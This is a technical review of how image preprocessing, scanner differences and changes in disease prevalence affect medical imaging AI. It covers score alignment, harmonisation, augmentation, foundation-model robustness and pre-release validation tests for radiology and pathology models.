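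If the AUC does fall, UPA can make the failure harder to notice. Suppose blurred images move the cancer scores in the bell-curve example from N(2,1) to N(1,1), which lowers the AUC to 0.76. UPA would keep the share of women flagged at its usual 5.5%, so the recall rate would look normal even though sensitivity had fallen from 64% to about 27%.

### When the disease becomes more or less common

UPA forces the share of flagged patients to match the reference set. This is the right correction only if the disease is about as common in both places, because

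share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

where p is the frequency of the disease. Take the bell-curve model again, with a reference set in which 10% of patients are ill. It flags 0.10 × 64% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.9% of them. A second hospital has identical image processing, but 30% of its patients are ill, so the model correctly flags 22.7%. UPA treats the surplus as a fault and lowers the scores until the model flags only 10.9%. Sensitivity falls from 64% to 34%, although nothing was wrong with the images. In the opposite direction, from 30% to 10%, UPA would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 16%.

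The same problem is much smaller in screening. If the frequency of cancer doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%, sensitivity drops only from 64% to 62%, because nearly all the scores still come from healthy women. UPA therefore suits a screening programme far better than an emergency department, where the mix of patients can change with a flu season or a new referral rule.

Roschewitz and colleagues state that UPA assumes a roughly constant disease frequency. If the new frequency is known, they recommend resampling the reference set to match it. They also tested UPA on pathology images, changing the disease frequency but not how the images were made. The further the frequency moved from that of the reference set, the more UPA altered the scores. They present this as a way to detect a change in frequency, but these alterations would be errors if a hospital let UPA apply them automatically.

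Other researchers start from the opposite assumption. The workflow in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) estimates how common the disease is at the new hospital, then uses that estimate to recalibrate the scores and reset the decision rule. Such corrections generally assume that the images of diseased and healthy patients look the same as before. If a hospital's scores rise, it has to know whether the images or the patients changed before it can choose between the two remedies, and it may not be able to tell from the scores alone.

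In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues describe a program for distinguishing changes in disease frequency from changes in the images. It compares new images with a reference set, using both the model's scores and a general numerical description of each image from a network trained on everyday photographs. If something has changed, the program estimates the new disease frequency, resamples the reference set to match it and compares again. Any remaining difference in the image descriptions must come from the images. In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, with 500 images or 250 mammography examinations at a time, the program correctly identified changes in disease frequency 91% of the time on average and changes in the images 87% of the time. When the proportion of women and the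 disease frequency changed together, it recognised the combination 75% of the time.

This still does not identify a processing change, because the program cannot distinguish the effect of a new scanner on the images from that of a higher proportion of women. The hospital would have to check other records, such as patient ages and the software version in the image header.

The evidence for UPA comes from people with a commercial interest in it. The 2023 paper lists Kheiron, the company behind the Grampian model, among its affiliations. AuntMinnie's *Kheiron appoints London academic as head of machine learning* reports that the company gave the job to Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, the paper's last author, who had advised it since 2016. In their later paper, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues disclose that Glocker works part-time for DeepHealth, another imaging AI company, and he acknowledges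 support from a Royal Academy of Engineering research chair that also carries Kheiron's name. A correction that needs no diagnoses would make such companies' products cheaper to maintain. However, the researchers published their code and the model's scores, so others can check the calculations. The pathology images are also public, though most of the mammograms are not.

### A chest X-ray product at its default threshold

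Some hospitals use a product at the threshold it comes with. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, made by the Istanbul company HeviAI, at its default threshold of 0.50. The X-rays came from 940 adults at four hospitals in Istanbul, Izmir, Ankara and Sofia. All the patients also had a CT scan within two weeks, or within two days for findings that change quickly. A finding counted as present if CT confirmed it and radiologists could also see it on the X-ray. A detection counted as correct only if the software marked the right place.

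The table gives the overall results, with the lowest and highest results from individual hospitals in brackets. The last column is the share of the software's positive results that were wrong.

| Finding | Patients with it | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % | Wrong positives, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 197 | 84 (69–91) | 87 (81–95) | 37 |
| Consolidation or opacity | 172 | 77 (43–86) | 82 (73–92) | 52 |
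| Collapsed lung tissue | 143 | 64 (56–68) | 91 (81–100) | 44 |
| Nodule or mass | 91 | 77 (58–83) | 89 (83–94) | 57 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 42 | 74 (67–100) | 95 (90–97) | 57 |
| Fracture | 32 | 91 (85–100) | 98 (97–99) | 42 |
| Air around the lungs | 21 | 90 (88–100) | 98 (96–100) | 53 |

Specificity for consolidation ranged from 73% to 92% across hospitals, so the highest false-alarm rate was more than three times the lowest. The sensitivity ranges are less reliable. Basar and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of them, but not all of these can be right. For example, the software missed only two of the 21 patients with air around the lungs. According to the published counts, both were in Izmir, but so were 17 of the 21 patients. If the misses had fallen at random, both would have been in Izmir 65% of the time.

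A different threshold at each hospital might have evened out these results, but the researchers could not test this or calculate an AUC because they received only a yes or no for each finding, without the underlying scores. In the published counts, the lowest sensitivity for consolidation, 43%, fits only the Istanbul hospital, where the software found 6 of 14 cases. The lowest share of correct positives, 7%, must also come from there. It implies about 77 false alarms among 285 patients, which matches the lowest specificity, 73%. If the scores had only shifted up or down, either sensitivity or specificity would have risen. Because both were low, a shifted threshold alone is an unlikely explanation, although 14 cases are too few to be sure. The Istanbul patients may instead have had milder disease that was harder to see.

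The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the finding is. Fluid around the lungs was present in 4% of patients in Istanbul and 33% in Sofia. If the software had its overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87% at both hospitals, 23% of positives would be correct in Istanbul and 76% in Sofia. Most of the reported range, from 14% to 89%, could therefore arise without any change in the software's accuracy.

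The four hospitals used X-ray machines from Siemens, Samsung, GE and Fujifilm. The researchers list image processing as one possible cause of the differences, along with the mix of patients, portable machines and the direction of the X-ray beam, but they do not claim to know which mattered. Separating these causes would require the continuous scores. UPA needs them too, because it cannot align yes-or-no answers.

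## Standardising the images or training for variety

Score alignment corrects a model's output, but developers can also act earlier. They can change a hospital's images to resemble the training images, which researchers call harmonisation or standardisation, or they can train the model on images varied enough that the differences have little effect on its output. In the notation of the first section, standardisation changes g′ to match g, and training for variety changes f until f∘g and f∘g′ give nearly the same output.

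The simplest way to standardise images is to distribute the preprocessing program with the model, as nnU-Net does, but this leaves in place the differences that come from the scanners. Harmonisation methods try to remove those differences too.

### Matching the contrast of chest X-rays

Histogram matching gives each pixel the value that has the same rank in a reference image. If 30% of the pixels in a hospital's X-ray are at or below 900, and 30% of those in the reference are at or below 1,200, then 900 becomes 1,200. Histogram equalisation is the special case in which the reference's pixel values are evenly spread.

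In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods. They trained networks to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays using 5,763 images from one digital system in a Vietnamese hospital, then tested them on images from six other hospitals. Four of these used computed radiography, an older technique in which a separate reader scans the exposed plate. The baseline network had no contrast processing. Three others each used one of unsharp masking, CLAHE or histogram equalisation. The last used the researchers' own "XM-pipeline", which stretches the histogram, sets the darkest value inside the lungs as black, and randomly varies contrast, sharpness and noise during training. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over ten training runs.

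| Test images | Baseline | Unsharp masking | CLAHE | Equalisation | XM-pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Indonesia, digital | 0.898 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| China, digital | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Indonesia, computed radiography 1 | 0.899 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| Indonesia, computed radiography 2 | 0.658 | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 0.944 |
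| USA, computed radiography | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.977 |
| Indonesia, mobile computed radiography | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.949 |

The five networks were within 0.008 of each other at the training hospital but up to 0.400 apart on the second Indonesian computed radiography system. Equalisation recovered most of the performance the baseline lost there, which suggests that the images differed in brightness range. An inverted grey scale is an unlikely cause, because equalisation keeps pixel values in the same order and would have left the image inverted. Unsharp masking made the loss worse. It sharpens every image but does not remove differences in brightness, so applying it everywhere did not make the images alike.

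The XM-pipeline had the highest AUC on every set, but plain equalisation achieved 72% to 91% of the pipeline's gain over the baseline on five of the six external sets. On the sixth, from the mobile machine, equalisation did not help. The rest of the gain could come from the different histogram method or from the random variation in training, because the paper's main comparison changes both. The gains over the baseline were also smaller on three large public collections, at 0.007 to 0.022.

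Shin and colleagues also altered the test images from the training hospital. After strong sharpening, the AUC was 0.960 with the XM-pipeline and 0.729 with equalisation. Equalisation rearranges grey levels, which cannot undo sharpening, so the difference is plausibly a benefit of varied training. However, the test used the same kinds of change that the XM-pipeline used in training. The paper's listed affiliations include RadiSen, a company with an AI engineering division.

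### Removing the ribs and the background

Other methods remove parts of the image that differ between hospitals. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, trained networks to recognise chest X-rays with lung nodules, using 247 images from a Japanese collection. All six versions of their pipeline equalised the histogram, but they differed in whether a program blacked out everything except the lungs, cropped the image to the lungs, or suppressed the ribs.

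The external test used 280 X-rays from 157 American patients. The researchers reported that the model did not generalise with equalisation alone. Blacking out the background without suppressing the ribs made the external results worse. With the full pipeline, including rib suppression and cropping, the model classified 89% of the external images correctly.

That 89% is a sensitivity, because every external image came from a patient with lung cancer. A program that always answered "nodule" would have scored 100%. The study cannot show whether rib suppression helped the network recognise nodules or only raised the scores it would give any image, including those of healthy people.

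The internal scores don't reliably predict external performance either. After each training round, the researchers discarded the nodule image that the models had misclassified most often, until only 93 of the original 154 remained. The version with equalisation alone then had the highest internal AUC of the six, 0.935, but failed on the external images.

The pipeline also removes some signs of disease. Part of each lung lies behind the heart and the diaphragm, and the mask blacks out those regions along with any nodules in them. Two of the five hardest training images for the models had nodules behind the heart. The researchers dropped four of the external images because the program failed to produce usable lung masks for them, but a hospital can't exclude patients for that reason. Fluid and severe pneumonia turn the lung white, so a program that identifies lungs by their darkness may well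 fail most often on the sickest people.

Equalisation has a similar weakness. If disease whitens both lungs evenly, the X-ray has fewer dark pixels than usual, and equalisation stretches the remaining values until the darkest are black again. This removes some of the whitening that was a sign of disease.

### Stain colours and CT kernels

Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. The exact colours depend on the laboratory and the slide scanner. In a public collection of lymph node slides, images from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates.

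Stain normalisation tries to remove such differences. The Reinhard method shifts and scales the colours until their mean and standard deviation match those of a reference image. The Macenko method first separates the two stains. If I₀ is the light that reaches the camera through clear glass and I is the light that passes through the tissue, then for each colour channel

−log(I/I₀) = c_H × v_H + c_E × v_E

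where c_H and c_E are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at that pixel, and v_H and v_E describe how strongly each stain absorbs that colour. The software estimates the v values for the slide and replaces them with those of the reference. It largely preserves the pattern of stain amounts, although it usually rescales their overall range.

The Reinhard method can erase a sign of disease because it doesn't distinguish an image darkened by more stain from one darkened by more nuclei. Suppose the reference has a mean brightness of 160, and an image packed with tumour cells has a mean of 130 because nuclei are dark. Raising the mean to 160 makes these nuclei paler than identical nuclei elsewhere. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* warns that normalisation can over-correct unusual slides and damage the visible structure of the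 tissue, but it reports no measurements to support this.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested whether normalisation prevents shortcuts when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Reinhard normalisation protected less well than Macenko normalisation. When the correlation was perfect, the AUC of several models stayed near zero after Reinhard normalisation, because enough of the hospital's colour remained for the models to use. The test presumably reversed the link between hospital and diagnosis, since an AUC of zero means that a model ranks every positive case below every negative one.

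CT has a comparable problem with reconstruction kernels. A converter can estimate how a scan would look with another kernel by multiplying each spatial frequency by the ratio of the two kernels' W(f). Going from sharp to soft is easy because it only weakens fine detail. Going from soft to sharp is harder. If the soft kernel kept 5% of some frequency and the sharp one kept all of it, the converter has to multiply that frequency by 20, which also amplifies any remaining noise. A neural network can produce a cleaner result, but some of the detail it restores is a guess.

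The difference between soft and sharp kernels seems to be similar across manufacturers, which is encouraging for converters. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), a program trained to tell soft from sharp reconstructions on three manufacturers' scans did so on a fourth manufacturer's with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. But the kernel field in the file header was identical for reconstructions that the nodule model treated very differently. A converter that relied on the header would therefore leave some scans unconverted, so it would need to recognise the kernel from the pixels.

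### Varied and synthetic training images

Augmentation means altering training images at random while keeping their reference answers. A developer might brighten an X-ray, blur it or add noise each time it is used in training. The network then gains nothing by relying on a particular brightness or sharpness. Variety left in the training scans may have a similar effect, as it seemed to in Pang and colleagues' study.

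SynthSeg, a program for outlining brain structures, takes augmentation much further and trains its network on entirely synthetic scans. It makes each training example as follows:

1. The program takes an existing map that assigns every voxel to a structure, such as white matter, and warps it at random.
2. It draws a random average brightness and a random spread for each structure, and fills the structure with values from that bell curve.
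3. It adds a random bias field and changes the contrast.
4. It blurs the image and lowers its resolution to imitate thick slices, then resamples it to the original grid.
5. The network tries to recover the warped map from the resulting image.

In one synthetic training image, white matter may have an average brightness of 140 and grey matter 80, while in the next the values may be 60 and 200. Many of these contrasts do not occur on any scanner. Because brightness does not consistently identify a tissue, the network has to learn the shape and arrangement of the structures, which stay much the same in T1, T2 and other kinds of scan. The reference outlines are also exact, since the program generated the image from them.

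SynthSeg's approach works for structures that a label map can describe. A tumour missing from the maps is also missing from the training images, and randomising brightness destroys information if the brightness itself is the sign of disease. SynthSeg also still does some standardisation, resampling every new scan to 1 mm voxels and rescaling its intensities.

### An aneurysm detector that transferred

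In *Reproducibility and across-site transferability of an improved deep learning approach*, Vach, Wolf and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on MRI scans that show flowing blood as bright. The 235 training scans all came from Siemens machines at one German hospital. They tested the network on 70 scans from Siemens machines elsewhere and 70 from other makers' machines, mostly Philips and GE. At least half of the scans in each set contained aneurysms.

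Vach and colleagues believe that "minimal" preprocessing led to the good transfer. Their preprocessing was minimal compared with an earlier study that stripped the skull, sometimes with manual adjustments, but their best pipeline still included N4 bias field correction, resampling to 1 mm voxels, cropping to a fixed box and intensity normalisation. They trained a separate network for each pipeline, including one with no preprocessing.

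| Preparation | False alarms per scan, Siemens | Sensitivity, Siemens | False alarms per scan, other makers | Sensitivity, other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 0.94 | 3,221 | 0.89 |
| N4, 1 mm voxels, normalisation | 1.96 | 0.97 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| The same with cropping | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| The same with cropping, 0.5 mm voxels | 6.56 | 0.97 | 5.90 | 0.94 |
| Skull stripping, N4, 1 mm voxels, normalisation | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

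Without preprocessing, the network produced 3,221 false alarms per scan on the other makers' machines, so the study is better evidence for standardisation than against it. It does not show which preprocessing step helped, because every pipeline combined N4, resampling and normalisation. Kondrateva and colleagues' results for tumours suggest that N4 contributed least.

The study supports leaving out skull stripping. The automatic tool tends to remove tissue at the base of the skull, where many aneurysms are. Sensitivity on scans from other makers' scanners was 0.78 with skull stripping and 0.92 without it, a difference of six or seven of the 47 aneurysms. The two pipelines also ran the remaining steps in a different order, so skull stripping may not explain the whole difference. Cropping to a fixed box avoids errors in finding the edge of the brain, but it misses any aneurysm outside the box.

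Variety in the training scans may also have helped, since they came from seven Siemens models, about half of them 1.5 tesla and half 3 tesla. However, the model is far from ready to work alone. Its specificity was 0.38 on the Siemens scans and 0.53 on the others, so it marked at least one false aneurysm in roughly half of the patients who had none.

### Do foundation models ignore the scanner?

Developers pretrain foundation models on up to millions of images, which provides variety on a much larger scale. The largest tests of whether this keeps the scanner or laboratory from affecting the models' output come from pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines.

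Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, compared 14 networks, 13 of them pathology models, on 384 breast cancer slides. Each slide was scanned on the same five scanners, so the tissue and staining were identical across scans. For most networks, the numerical descriptions of a slide changed markedly with the scanner. Classifiers built on these descriptions kept similar AUCs across scanners, but their predicted probabilities shifted, so a threshold that suited one scanner could be wrong for another. No model was reliably robust. Models trained on both images and text seemed more robust than the rest but were not among the most accurate.

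Hospitals differ in staining and tissue preparation as well as in scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that their descriptions predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 models and found robustness deficits in all of them. Stain normalisation and a statistical correction of the descriptions reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

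More training data helps but does not guarantee robustness. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the Kömen study found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. The square of this correlation is 0.48, so the amount of data leaves about half of the variation in robustness unexplained. Thiringer and colleagues found that neither scale nor recency reliably predicted robustness to differences between scanners.

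Developers can instead train a model explicitly to ignore the scanner. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this while training classifiers for a particular task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjusts the foundation model itself. Its method, SPECTRA, uses tissue that a laboratory prepared with 13 staining protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Given a small image from one combination of stain and scanner, the model must find the image of the same spot among 900 from another combination. Because all 900 share one stain and one scanner, the model can identify the match only from the tissue.

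The researchers measured robustness with an index from Kömen and colleagues. It considers the images that a model places closest to a given one:

index = SO/(SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same hospital. If SO is 600 and OS is 200, the index is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. SPECTRA raised the index for all seven models tested, from a range of 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training.

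On the images used to compute the index, the accuracy of a simple classifier that copies the nearest neighbours' labels changed much less, by between −0.005 and +0.003. The extra robustness might matter more where hospital and disease are correlated, as they were in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. On separate benchmarks, SPECTRA improved every model's average performance in predicting gene activity and in classifying whole slides. But calibration, the main weakness that Thiringer and colleagues had found, got worse for several models.

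According to the SPECTRA paper, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten models and improved their robustness and average performance. It also says that the preprint had no method section as of September 2026, so others cannot reproduce the procedure.

There is less evidence for foundation models in radiology. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) tested whether CT models could retrieve similar cases, and all performed near chance. The researchers suggest that the scanner, the kernel and the imaged region can affect the models' descriptions of scans more than the disease does. *REFORM-3D* (2026) compared ways of handling different voxel spacings and found that a method could make a model's descriptions more stable without making them more useful on scans with another spacing. Robustness scores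 should therefore be reported with accuracy scores, since a model that gave every scan the same description would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own images

A hospital that has the model's weights can also continue training on its own labelled images. Like varied training, this changes the model, but it is meant to suit one site. Gao and colleagues tried it after correcting the resizing of their handheld ultrasound images. For each of 18 patients, they fine-tuned copies of the fetal head model on 2 to 27 images from other patients, then used the copies to measure the fetal head in the held-out patient. They repeated this with five random selections of images for each training set size.

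| Training images | Error against manual tracing (mm) | Error against hospital record (mm) | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.49 | 17.06 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11.79 | 18.38 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 10.59 | 17.94 | 7.8% |
| 8 | 9.53 | 16.93 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 9.53 | 15.69 | 4.4% |
| 27 | 8.67 | 16.00 | 3.3% |

Training on two images made the model significantly worse at reproducing the tracings (p = 0.0022). Its error against the hospital record also rose, but not significantly. Every copy trained for 600 steps, so the network saw each image 600 times when there were two, and about 180 times when there were 27. Fewer steps might have done less damage. The researchers tested lower learning rates only with 27 images.

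From two images upwards, the error against the hospital record fell by about 0.75 mm with each doubling of the training set, but no number of images gave a significant improvement over the unmodified model. The best result, with 16 images, was 1.37 mm better (p = 0.143), and a study of this size could detect only differences of about 3 mm or more. An improvement of 3 mm would take roughly 160 images if the trend continued, which is not guaranteed. The fine-tuned models also learned from tracings that differed from the hospital record by 10.44 mm on average, so even copying the tracings perfectly would have left much of the error.

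A few local images can be more useful when added to a larger training set than when they replace it. According to Thiringer and colleagues' summary, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of rare tumours, partly restored the classifier's performance by adding a small number of differently stained slides to its training data. Mixing old and new images also makes the network less likely to forget what it learned before.

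### Which approach suits which images

For chest X-rays, the evidence favours standardising contrast first, then adding random variation during training. Equalisation produced most of the gain in Shin and colleagues' study, while varied training is the more promising way to handle differences in sharpness and noise. Lung masks and rib suppression have much weaker support because the external test of these methods included no healthy people.

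Once brain MRI scans have the same voxel size and intensity scale, training on synthetic images is well suited to outlining normal structures across different kinds of scan. For small lesions near the skull, cropping the scan with a wide margin around the brain is safer than automatic skull stripping.

In pathology, changing the model looks more promising than changing the colours, because stain normalisation leaves traces of the hospital in the images, while SPECTRA improved robustness without a general loss of accuracy. The two approaches can be combined, but a laboratory would still have to check the predicted probabilities on each scanner.

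No published study seems to have compared converting CT kernels with training on mixed kernels, using the same scans and the same task. Mammography lacks such a comparison too. Verboom and colleagues restored performance by adding unprocessed images to the training set, but they did not try converting those images instead. For handheld ultrasound, correcting the proportions of the image helped far more than fine-tuning in the one small study that tried both.

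To compare the remedies directly, researchers would train four copies of a network on the same images: one with neither remedy, one with standardisation, one with varied training and one with both. They would then test all four on images from the same unfamiliar machines. Shin and colleagues came close to this, but they did not test the new histogram method with ordinary augmentation, which would have shown how much the added variety contributed.

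## Tests a developer can run before release

Standardised images and varied training can both make a model less dependent on its preprocessing, but a developer still has to measure the dependence that remains. Four tests can do this before any hospital installs the product. A parity test compares the training software with the deployed software and needs no diagnoses. A preprocessing swap replaces steps of the pipeline, and a stress test alters the images artificially. A held-out-vendor test leaves one manufacturer's images out of training, so the network has to be trained again for each manufacturer.

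### Parity between two programs

Developers often train a model with one program and deliver it inside another. Researchers might write the training pipeline in Python, for example, and engineers might rewrite it in C++ with different libraries. A parity test checks whether both programs turn the same DICOM file into the same numbers:

1. The developer runs a set of reference files through the training pipeline and saves the array of pixel values after every step, from decoding to normalisation.
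2. The same files go through the deployed pipeline, which saves its arrays at the same points.
3. A script compares the shape, the data type and the largest difference between corresponding values at each point.
4. The model scores both final arrays, and the script compares the scores.

The choice of test files matters more than their number. If 1% of a hospital's files have an unusual header, a random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Picking unusual files on purpose is safer. These include MONOCHROME1 X-rays, 12-bit images in 16-bit files, files without a display window, very narrow images and series with their slices in reverse order.

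Comparing arrays after every step shows where two pipelines diverge. The largest pixel difference is more useful than the average, which barely changes if a resizing routine erases a bright dot of 10 pixels from an image of a million pixels.

A reasonable pass criterion for whole-number arrays is that they match exactly. Decimal calculations normally produce tiny differences because processors round and add numbers differently, so the developer needs to set a tolerance before the test. No file should cross the decision threshold. Libraries that decode JPEG files differently, as in *SysNoise*, will fail the exact-match criterion. The developer can then ship the library used in training or measure the harm with a preprocessing swap.

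A parity test cannot find an error that both programs share. If both mirror every chest X-ray, all the arrays still match. The test also misses all scanner processing and anything the hospital does to a file before the product receives it.

### Swapping one step at a time

A preprocessing swap measures the mismatch effect one pipeline step at a time. The developer keeps the images and weights fixed and replaces one step with a version that a hospital might plausibly use, such as another resizing routine or a different window. For each swap, the developer records how far individual scores move and how many patients the model misclassifies at its release threshold, as well as the change in AUC, because a shift like the one in Grampian might not show up in the AUC alone.

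Steps can interact, so the developer should also test the swaps in pairs. A pipeline with six steps and one alternative for each has 6 single swaps and 15 pairs, far fewer than the 63 possible combinations. Suppose one swap lowers sensitivity by 2 percentage points and another by 3, but both together lower it by 12. The interaction accounts for 12 − 2 − 3 = 7 points, which testing each swap alone would miss. Two errors can also cancel out, as when two programs each invert the same X-ray.

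A model passes if no preprocessing swap lowers its performance by more than a limit the developer set in advance. If a swap does, the product can check incoming images for that difference and correct or reject those that have it. The test covers only the swaps the developer thought to include.

Developers without reference answers can still compare a model's outputs on clean and altered versions of the same scan. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) does this for TumorSynth, a program that outlines brain structures and tumours, by calculating the Dice score between the two sets of outlines. The paper treats this score as a measure of stability, not accuracy, since a model that makes the same mistake on both versions would score 1.

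*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (2026), the wrist study mentioned earlier for its blur and JPEG results, includes a real swap. The scaphoid is a small wrist bone whose fractures are easy to miss. Researchers in Taiwan fine-tuned a convolutional network on 5,286 X-rays and tested it on 640 others, 46% of which had a fracture. A separate program finds the bone, and the network receives a 240 × 240 pixel crop.

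In training, the software applied the display window from the header and then stretched each image between its own darkest and brightest values. The substituted method mapped the full 12-bit range, 0 to 4,095, directly onto 0 to 255. The researchers also shrank whole X-rays before cropping them and took screenshots in the image viewers MicroDicom and ImageJ. The values in the table are percentages, and specificity was calculated from the published precision and recall.

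| Preparation | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.0 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Direct 12-bit scaling | 91.9 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Shrunk to 1,000 pixels wide | 86.7 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Shrunk to 600 pixels wide | 81.7 | 90.2 | 74.5 |
| MicroDicom screenshot, 900 × 1,050 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| MicroDicom screenshot, 550 × 780 | 82.8 | 90.2 | 76.5 |
| ImageJ screenshot, 600 pixels wide | 78.1 | 88.1 | 69.6 |

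Direct scaling reduced the number of correct answers from 589 to 588. The answer changed in only a few cases, where the network's scores for "fracture" and "no fracture" had been unusually close. This is reassuring for this network and this hospital, but the two methods give nearly the same image if the pixel values already span most of the range. The swap could do more harm on a collection of underexposed X-rays.

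Lower resolution can explain most of the loss from the MicroDicom screenshots, since shrinking images to similar widths had a similar effect by itself. It does not fully explain the ImageJ result. The paper describes the ImageJ screenshots as having the worst resolution, but the smaller MicroDicom screenshots were narrower and scored better. ImageJ also displayed the full 12-bit range, but that change alone had done almost no harm. The lower resolution and the full range may have interacted, or ImageJ may shrink images for display with a rougher routine. Swapping the steps in pairs could distinguish these explanations.

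### How many diseased cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. In an unpaired design, the old pipeline processes one group of patients and the new pipeline another. The number of diseased patients needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 683

or 1,366 in total. In a paired design, both pipelines process the same patients. Cases that both find or both miss then carry no information about the difference, and the required number depends on d, the share of cases in which the two results disagree:

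n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.05²)]² / 0.05²

| Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after | Diseased patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 7% | 2% | 281 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 689 |

In the last row, the two pipelines agree only as often as they would by chance, so pairing reduces the number of patients needed by little more than using each patient twice does. Changing the preprocessing normally leaves most results unchanged, so 200 to 300 diseased patients may be enough. If 8 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer, a developer would need about 35,000 examinations to collect 281 cancers. But the developer can collect them from several years of screening, because measuring sensitivity doesn't require healthy women.

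A non-significant result should not count as a pass. Suppose that, in a test set with 100 cancers, a preprocessing swap makes the model miss 7 it had detected and detect 2 it had missed. Sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points, but an exact paired test gives p = 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 11. The developer should set the largest tolerable loss and require the whole interval to stay below it.

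### Stress tests with artificial changes

A stress test alters images to imitate conditions that the developer has no examples of. The developer takes a labelled test set and makes copies with altered contrast, sharpness, resolution, rotation or compression, applying each change at several strengths. The developer then runs the unchanged model on the copies and records its errors at the release threshold. The model passes if its errors stay within a fixed limit at every strength that a clinic could realistically produce.

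To set that range, the developer needs to link each change to a physical cause. For abdominal CT, *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) links blur to differences in how sharply scanners depict a point, added noise to detector noise, and shrinking then enlarging the image to differences in resolution. The added noise has a standard deviation of 10 or 25, presumably in 8-bit grey levels. The paper uses a 400 HU window, so one grey level is about 1.6 HU and the two noise levels would be about 16 and 39 HU. A CT physicist can compare noise in HU with that of a real scanner, which is hard to do with noise in grey levels.

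In a 2024 study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, Santomartino and her colleagues stress tested a model that estimates bone age, a measure of a child's skeletal maturity, from hand X-rays. The model had won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model and its limitations. The 2024 study used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 images from the Digital Hand Atlas that were new to the model. On unaltered images, the error did not differ significantly between the two sets, so the model would have passed external validation.

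The bone age model did much worse on altered images. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, an article about the published paper, reports that 15 of 21 transformations changed the average error significantly. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report from the conference where Santomartino first presented the work, gives the largest example. Turning the images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The average estimate fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months, so most of the error made children appear less mature, by about three years on average. Clinically significant errors, which would change the diagnosis, also rose by 30%.

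A radiologist would correct an upside-down hand image, but an automated connection that sends images to the model might not. When a representative of the product's maker asked how often such changes occur in practice, Santomartino conceded that some were extreme but said that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and that milder changes had also caused errors. Both image collections were carefully curated, so a hospital's own images might produce larger errors even when unaltered.

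The scaphoid study applied its changes to the cropped image of the bone. In the table, the structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely the altered image resembles the original, and a value of 1 means the two are identical. The other figures are percentages.

| Change | SSIM | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Slight blur (σ = 1) | 0.98 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 78.6 |
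| Strong blur (σ = 3) | 0.87 | 72.0 | 84.1 | 61.7 |
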